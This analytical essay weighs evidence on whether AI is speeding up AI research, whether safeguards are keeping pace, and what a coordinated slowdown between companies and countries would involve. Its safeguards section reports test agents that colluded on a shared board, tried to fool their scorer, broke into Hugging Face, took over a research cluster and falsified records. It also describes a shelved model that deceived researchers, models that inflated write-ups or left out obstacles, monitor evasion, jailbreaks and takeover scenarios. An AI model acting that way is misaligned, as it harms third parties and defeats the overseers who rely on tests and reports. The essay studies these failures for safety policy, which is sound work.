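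Public models show no clear acceleration. On Epoch AI's list of the best public models at each date, the top score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 155.1 that December, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, a gain of about 7.5 points in each half-year. These scores are uncertain by two or three points, so they could easily miss a modest speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration becomes clear only when one includes models that Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released. That is plausible, since AI's help would appear first in a company's newest models. But the public can't reproduce the scores of unreleased models and has to take them on trust.

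Something other than AI research assistants may have caused the doubling. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Perhaps each company sped up once, when it learned to train reasoning on a large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

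Other data fit this explanation fairly well. In April, Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found it on three, around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which used unusual machine-learning puzzles and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, followed a straight line throughout. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. It considers AI the main cause only of the current pace, and the evidence that would distinguish its view from nostalgebraist's has been redacted.

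AI assistance has probably sped up Anthropic's progress at least somewhat, since METR saw far more than it could publish and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. "Twice as fast" is a rough estimate for one company, and the 80% is a guess.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Suppose METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, argues that AI must then be speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Her reasoning goes as follows:

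1. Capability grows through larger training runs as well as better methods, and AI mainly speeds up the methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth, methods have to improve 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Better methods need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed is the square root of labour for a given amount of compute, so labour has to rise by 2² to 3², or 4- to 9-fold.
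3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, the gain in labour has to be larger still, perhaps 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. She compares a tenfold gain to a researcher getting ten days of work done in one day. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, since people in a team have to wait for and explain things to one another.

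The match provides less support than it seems to, because staff estimates are unreliable and the 10-fold figure comes from multiplying several uncertain assumptions. If AI has raised the pace by a factor of 1.4, which is the figure when all developers are included, the first two steps imply only about 3-fold. But the third step's point about β implies that a company needs more and more help from AI just to stay at double speed, so a steady pace doesn't show that AI's contribution has stopped growing.

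### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' prediction error on unseen text after the first stage of training. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between. Loss can keep falling for a long time, whereas test scores stop improving once models answer nearly every question correctly.

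Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. Further cuts in loss normally take more and more compute, so a steeper fall needs either a sudden jump in compute or much better methods.

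The record does not show who found those methods, however. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI was catching up, using ideas people already had and chips it had already bought.

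The data support at least half of this. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The factor of seven is large partly because progress before 2026 was slow. Changes in how the models split text into pieces may also have distorted the comparison, and OpenAI's test text, taken from its own code, is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

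Loss also doesn't measure the effects of later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. That gap is about a year and a half of progress at 15 points a year, the recent pace of public models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replies to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve and likewise warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models practise tasks.

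The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but broader capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a long answer. A model with better pretraining may gain less from extra written reasoning, so its advantage shrinks in tests that allow a lot of it. If so, progress in pretraining has sped up, but users have so far noticed only part of the gain.

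### Evidence that AI isn't there yet

In an October report, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own work (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

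However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant something broader by the term than the report did, or the situation may have changed within weeks. Both accounts could also be true. If new discoveries had become hard enough to cut the pace by 20%, and AI's help had raised it by 25%, the index would rise at the same rate as before, because AI would have prevented a slowdown without accelerating progress.

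Two independent experiments tested whether AI can do research without people. In one, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Each model had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

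This test is hard and perhaps unfair. Epoch picked a method that had turned out well, presumably after many researchers had tried other things that didn't, and most human researchers with the same budget might also have missed it. Still, a model that could replace a leading researcher should do better than 15%. The inflated write-ups are a separate problem, because a researcher who has to recheck every result loses much of the time that AI saved.

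In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, had them write their own papers, and asked the original authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. A second model, running in different software, failed in the same ways. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the project's members wrote down their predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the study dates from July.

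Neither experiment contradicts METR, because AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. One Anthropic employee says that people have the ideas and models then test them about ten times faster. But the experiments do count against the claim that AI will soon run the whole research cycle without people. They suggest that choosing what to try and judging honestly whether it worked remain difficult for AI.

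Anthropic replies that these skills may matter less than people think, because "eureka" moments in AI are years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel and Han (2026) give this some support in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each combination of training recipe and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Collecting and filtering data is the kind of patient work that agents might do well.

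Their models used at most 10¹⁹ operations, well under a millionth of what a frontier model needs, so the balance could be different at full size. Paid experts also write some of the best data, and AI doesn't obviously make that faster. Anthropic is probably right that AI can accelerate research without having brilliant ideas, but that makes human judgement and experiments more of a bottleneck.

### What forecasters have concluded

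The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. It uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update changed little.

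In the November paper, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before that, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%.

The new dates are informed opinion from people who model the question carefully, but they add little independent evidence. The forecasters changed their dates mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's speed-up, they had much less reason to change them. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so well-informed forecasters have recently underestimated the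 pace. Pachocki also thinks AI could help discover a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

### How to tell faster coding from faster progress

Most of the published numbers count code, effort or money, which are inputs to research. Even good test results can mislead about useful output. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which the people who maintain software projects would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard test. Better measurements would look for results that differ depending on whether AI speeds up only the coding or the whole of research:

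| Measurement | If only coding is faster | If progress is faster |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, each year | Falls at the old rate | Falls faster |
| Successful ideas per unit of experiment compute | About the same | Rises |
| Improvements that still work in a full-size training run | About as many as before | More of them |
| Findings of teams randomly denied the newest model | As many as other teams | Fewer than other teams |

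The compute needed to reach a fixed score is the most useful measure because it separates better methods from bigger budgets. Public contests already measure this on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, people and agents compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time, and METR has sorted the improvements by who made them. The frontier companies could publish the compute figure for their own models without revealing their methods.

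Randomized trials are harder to arrange because a company would be reluctant to deny half its researchers its best tool. Anthropic's 14-day wait may offer a substitute, since embedded evaluators could compare how many experiments succeed before and after capability researchers switch to the new model. Two weeks is too short to detect a change in capability, but it might be long enough to tell whether researchers are learning more or just producing more output.

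None of these measurements would quickly settle the sign of λ−β, because a one-off doubling of speed looks the same at first as the start of a continuing acceleration. The difference should show within a year or so. Suppose Anthropic made two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, between October 2025 and October 2026. By October 2027, it would make about two more years' worth if the doubling was a one-off, or about four if its speed doubled again.

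## Are safeguards falling behind?

Faster progress is dangerous mainly if people's ability to understand and control AI doesn't keep up. Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei both think control is falling behind. Three questions about safeguards help test whether they are right. Do developers find serious problems before a model does damage? Do the problems get rarer or milder from one model to the next? Do the tests still measure what they should when a model can recognise that it is being tested? The record for 2026 is mixed on the second question and fairly bad on the other two.

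### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these 198 were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to see what the models could do.

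Some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

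Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how their automated scorer worked, rather than to find answers. Within four hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag, so they started large joint projects to fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that many kept going long after they had the right flag. Its scorer didn't check how they got the flag, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

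One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and then carried on, sometimes because their peers were doing it. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did so.

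The damage was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says they didn't affect customer data.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
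|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | OpenAI's security staff fixed some flaws and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had resumed its tests |
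| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the attack |
| 16 July | Were working their way into OpenAI's networks | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its role |

OpenAI thus had its first warning almost eight weeks before it understood what was happening. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face announced it. Hugging Face had caught the attack first, with the help of its own AI monitoring. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code, so it switched to an open-weight model.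 Stricter safeguards against misuse therefore have a drawback, since they can also hinder defenders.

Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the main model responsible and moved staff to security and alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in some frontier training and a longer pause for some larger runs, the biggest of which restarted on 28 August. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of all its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

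### An ordinary lapse or a new kind of failure

OpenAI had left out some fairly basic precautions. It had monitored only the workloads it considered riskiest, which didn't include these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling watching what agents do "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT.

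If these figures are right, OpenAI already had most of what it needed to prevent the incident and hadn't switched it on. That would support Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that fairly ordinary controls can contain very capable AI. But OpenAI tested its *current* monitoring on an incident it had already studied in detail, and monitoring usually looks better in hindsight. The outside researchers couldn't check the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of the investigation (Greenblatt 2026). Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. A team at OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access in May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were.

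More worryingly, OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents still got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. During one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents increasingly tried to get around their limits and contact one another. Training had rewarded some of this, so the model's behavior probably got worse as it became more capable.

The agents also recruited one another, which makes the usual way of measuring misbehaviour unreliable. Suppose that each agent that joins an attack draws in r others on average. If r is below 1, a single rogue agent leads to a total of

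1/(1 − r)

participants, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the group keeps growing until it runs out of agents to recruit. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the first message, so r was clearly above 1 at the start. A test of one agent at a time can't measure r at all. It also means that better-behaved agents could make either a huge difference or very little. If they bring r below 1, most outbreaks die out, but if r stays above 1, an outbreak just takes longer to start.

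Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had seen models escape their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity tests. Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These counts show that the behaviour is widespread, but not whether it is becoming more common, because we don't know how many runs each company or tester examined.

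The independent investigation had its own limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would cover and could redact what they published. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read it. They did receive about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and they say that, apart from the redactions they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Platformer notes that OpenAI wasn't legally required to publish this much detail, so people may know less about similar incidents elsewhere.

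### Amodei's 6 to 12 months

In September, Amodei warned that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months, which would be between March and September 2027. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost about $10 billion. That made it one of the most expensive cyberattacks so far, and the damage in Amodei's scenario would cost at least ten or twenty times as much.

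The incident supports the part about misalignment much better than the part about capability. It showed that hundreds of agents can join an attack nobody asked for and keep it up for days. But Hugging Face removed them fairly quickly, and many stopped on 12 July simply because their runs ended. They also got in each other's way, and they spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Taking over the internet would mean beating thousands of separate security teams and staying hidden from them. (The agents themselves wouldn't have to survive, though. They could write malicious software that kept running after someone had shut them down, as human attackers already do.)

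It is hard to judge whether 6–12 months is enough time to close that gap. By METR's uncertain estimates, the length of software tasks that leading models can complete roughly tripled in the year to August 2026. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 3 over Amodei's 6–12 months, or more if progress is accelerating. Nobody knows how much more capability a swarm would need to get from one company to the whole internet, and defenders will have better models too, so the dates are best read as an informed guess.

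His scenario also assumes that the misalignment stays about the same. OpenAI is now training against the specific behaviours it found, so its next models may be less prone to them. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capability soon. Whoever runs those models could leave the safeguards off, so such a swarm might be most likely to come from outside the frontier companies.

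Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, worries more about a different route. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that within six months frontier agents will likely be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised group running inside an AI company. That group could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. She feels that the July incident, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, is "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That percentage can't be checked against any scale, but her concern rests on a specific finding that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have targeted people instead.

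I find Cotra's route more plausible than Amodei's in the short run, because the agents had already taken control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an AI company gives them computing power and access they would have to steal elsewhere. This route is also easier to defend against, because a company can monitor its own machines and disconnect them from the internet, whereas nobody can do this for every machine on the internet.

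### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

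This looks like a safeguard working. OpenAI found a problem before customers did and gave up a release because of it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds it peculiar that anyone debates this, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

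It is also a warning that alignment may not improve along with capability. OpenAI tightened its alignment training after July and released GPT-6 Astra in September, but the more capable version due to follow still failed. If the two improved together, the stronger model should have been more likely to pass.

Both readings can be right, because a failed test is evidence about the test as well as the model. Suppose a company's tests catch a share d of its unsafe models. For each one they catch, the number they miss is on average

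(1 − d)/d

If the tests catch 90% of unsafe models, the company releases one unsafe model for every nine it stops. If they catch half, it releases one for every one it stops, and if they catch a quarter, it releases three. One shelved model shows that the tests can catch unsafe models, but little about what share they catch. Outsiders would learn more if they knew which tests the model failed and by how much. Baronchelli notes that the information released doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, and Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wants independent oversight of such decisions.

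Barez also points out that training a model to do better on the test where a problem showed up doesn't necessarily fix the cause. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. That may have been enough time to fix the cause, but passing the same tests wouldn't prove that OpenAI had done so.

Shelving a release also leaves the model inside the company, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model behind most of the July attack. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed the cancellation, partly addresses the risk from internal models. It argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation, though it describes full safety cases as a goal.

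### Evidence that safeguards are improving

OpenAI's own November tests are mostly encouraging. In its announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the company reported that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces and scored about the same on most of its other alignment tests. They did worse on two tests because they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

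Protection against misuse has improved more clearly. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and a universal one works for almost any request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, states that the time the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and several hours isn't long for a determined attacker who can share the result.

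Some evidence about biological weapons is also reassuring. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns help with novel weapons. It already treats an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which concerns help with existing weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that this kind of testing would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

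Hong and colleagues tested the danger more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt biology tasks in a real laboratory with or without AI models. AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks. About 5% of those with AI did so, against 7% of those without, which is four or five people in each group. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The models were also from mid-2025, well over a year behind today's.

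The biology results are only indirect evidence of whether safeguards are keeping up. They suggest models are less dangerous in this area than some people feared, so weaker safeguards may be enough for now. They don't show that the safeguards would work if a model became able to help with a novel weapon.

### Better behaved but harder to watch

The evidence on testing and monitoring is more worrying. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the Institute expected. This can happen even in a model that is safer in other ways. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but that its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing and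 that it can sometimes evade monitors in tests designed to make it try.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, had reported in February that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their preparations. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D for its plans to control superintelligence. The Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its reviewers grade mostly policies and disclosures, so the index is better evidence of missing plans than of how models behave.

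A model can behave better while the risk from it grows. Over a given period, the number of serious actions that nobody stops is roughly

N × m × (1 − d)

where N is the number of agent runs, m is the chance that a run goes seriously wrong, and d is now the share of such actions that monitors catch in time. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, one in 1,000 goes wrong, and its monitors catch 90% of those. One gets through. If the next model goes wrong half as often, but the company runs ten times as many agents and its monitors catch only 80%, ten get through. Each of them could also do more damage, because the model is more capable.

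Most of the good news in 2026 is about how often models misbehave (m), and most of the bad news is about how often monitors catch it (d). Developers can measure m much more easily, by running a model on thousands of tasks and counting what goes wrong. They can't count the actions their monitors miss in real use, so they usually have a model misbehave on purpose and measure how often the monitors notice. This overestimates d if models hide their behaviour better outside tests.

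## Can one company or country slow down alone?

If safeguards are falling behind, a company could slow down until they catch up, and some companies have done this on a small scale. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But as the employees argue in their letter, competition discourages any company from going much further alone.

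Dario Amodei thinks one company can still do a lot by example. In his November essay, he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and it has had some success. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access soon after Anthropic did. But letting evaluators in is a fairly small burden for a company, and a practice that could make it lose its lead is much harder to spread by example. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field.

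### Why everyone races

A simple game helps explain why the people making these calls turn to governments. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative and measure how good each outcome is for a company.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

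If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that cares mainly about safety could race, if it thinks the worst outcome is a careless rival in the lead.

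A government can change the payoffs. Suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that races, through fines or blocked releases. A lone racer then gets 2, and two racers get −1 each, so pacing is better whatever the other company does. A company that already wanted to pace no longer loses by doing so. This gives company leaders and staff a good reason to ask for rules that bind their own companies. Antitrust law gives them another reason, because it restricts agreements between rivals.

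The dilemma also assumes that racing alone is good for the racer. Someone who fears losing control of AI may doubt this, because a company can't benefit from its lead if its own system has escaped. Suppose the danger lowers a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2. Each company then does best by matching its rival, so both pacing and both racing are stable outcomes, meaning that neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Which outcome they reach depends on trust. With these numbers, A should pace only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pace. John Strand, who owns a security firm, describes this situation in TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* (not the employees' letter), saying that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

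Verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, helps in both versions of the game. Let q be the chance that A catches B racing in secret early enough to start racing as well, so that both get 1. B has the same chance of catching A. In the first version, a secret racer now gets on average

4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

which is less than the 3 from pacing if q is above one third. Early detection also protects the company that kept its promise, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Both effects reduce how much trust a company needs:

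| Chance of catching a secret racer in time | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 4 | Confidence needed if racing alone pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Pacing never pays | 50% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 60% | 33% | 20% |
| 80% | 13% | 10% |

Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, and they won't be. But inspectors do have to discover cheating before the cheater has built an unbeatable lead.

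### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

A government can punish companies in its own country for racing and send inspectors to check on them. Nobody can fine a superpower, so a slowdown between countries requires each country to prefer it. The main objection to pacing AI development is that China wouldn't prefer a slowdown.

President Trump made this objection in September, days after Amodei's first essay. According to TechRadar, he said that slowing down would let China catch up quickly, that the United States was leading and "frankly, I want to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the game's terms, he thinks racing alone is worth 4 or more. He had said much the same in May, when he refused to sign an early version of an order on AI oversight.

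In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, he recalls that Trump chose a pro-innovation strategy to win a global race and warns, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios adds that Chinese systems had by then caught up with the best American ones in two security evaluations.

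The size of the American lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, estimate that the United States might be able to pause for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If American companies worked at half speed, a six-month lead would last a year. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work. If that estimate is right, the United States couldn't gain that much time alone without losing its lead. Chinese developers might also slow down somewhat if they had fewer American advances to learn from, though nobody knows by how much.

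Trump's objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone. It is much weaker against a short one, and it doesn't apply to one that China joins. It also doesn't reflect how most Americans feel about the speed of AI. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. (The question didn't mention China.)

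The Chinese government was also critical, accusing those calling for a slowdown of "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering, confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, so Guo was probably responding to that at least as much as to the idea of pacing. In May, Guo had told reporters that China and the United States needed to work together on governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

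### A brake on whoever is behind

Dixian Siwei (2026), a Chinese commentary responding to Jakub Pachocki's essay, gives a fuller argument against slowing down. It was published on the WeChat account of the same name, and the business site Huxiu reposted it on 9 September under a headline saying that China mustn't be frightened by Silicon Valley's talk of brakes. The commentary clearly describes the interests of a country in second place, though it isn't official policy.

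The commentary calls a slowdown an asymmetric brake because it would preserve the leading country's position and keep the country behind from ever catching up. The writer thinks this would hold even if Pachocki were completely sincere. In the writer's view, international coordination would in practice decide who may enter the market, audits would give someone the power to certify products, and safety standards would turn one country's industrial lead into law. The writer compares this to the export lists and licences that already restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. The commentary concludes that China should do more safety work than others, but as a skill of its own.

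Trump expects a slowdown to help China catch up, while the commentary predicts that it would stop China from ever doing so. They are mostly describing different slowdowns, since Trump's would bind only Americans. But even a shared slowdown could have either effect, depending on the rule. A limit on how fast anyone may improve would keep the gap about the same, while a limit on how capable a model may be would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. Amodei's waiting period is closer to the first kind of limit and his capability thresholds to the second, so the complaint about freezing the ranking applies better to the waiting period.

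Verification can stop China from cheating on a deal, but it can't make China prefer the deal to a race. Suppose permanent second place is worth 0.8 to China and an open race is worth 1. China would choose the race even if inspections were perfect. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it second for good. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, presumably by cutting off chips and computing power, to get a mutual deal. In the game, this threat lowers the value of an open race to China. If that value fell to 0.5, China would prefer second place at 0.8. The MIRI draft would instead make the deal more attractive to China by stopping both countries from advancing towards superintelligence, and it accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead.

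### Talks and export controls at the same time

Amodei responds to the China objection by proposing to pursue coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He has long argued for the controls. In January, when Trump was easing the ban on selling advanced chips to China, Amodei told Bloomberg that the sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)).

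Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Restricting that access lets American companies slow down for longer before they lose the lead, even if talks with China fail.

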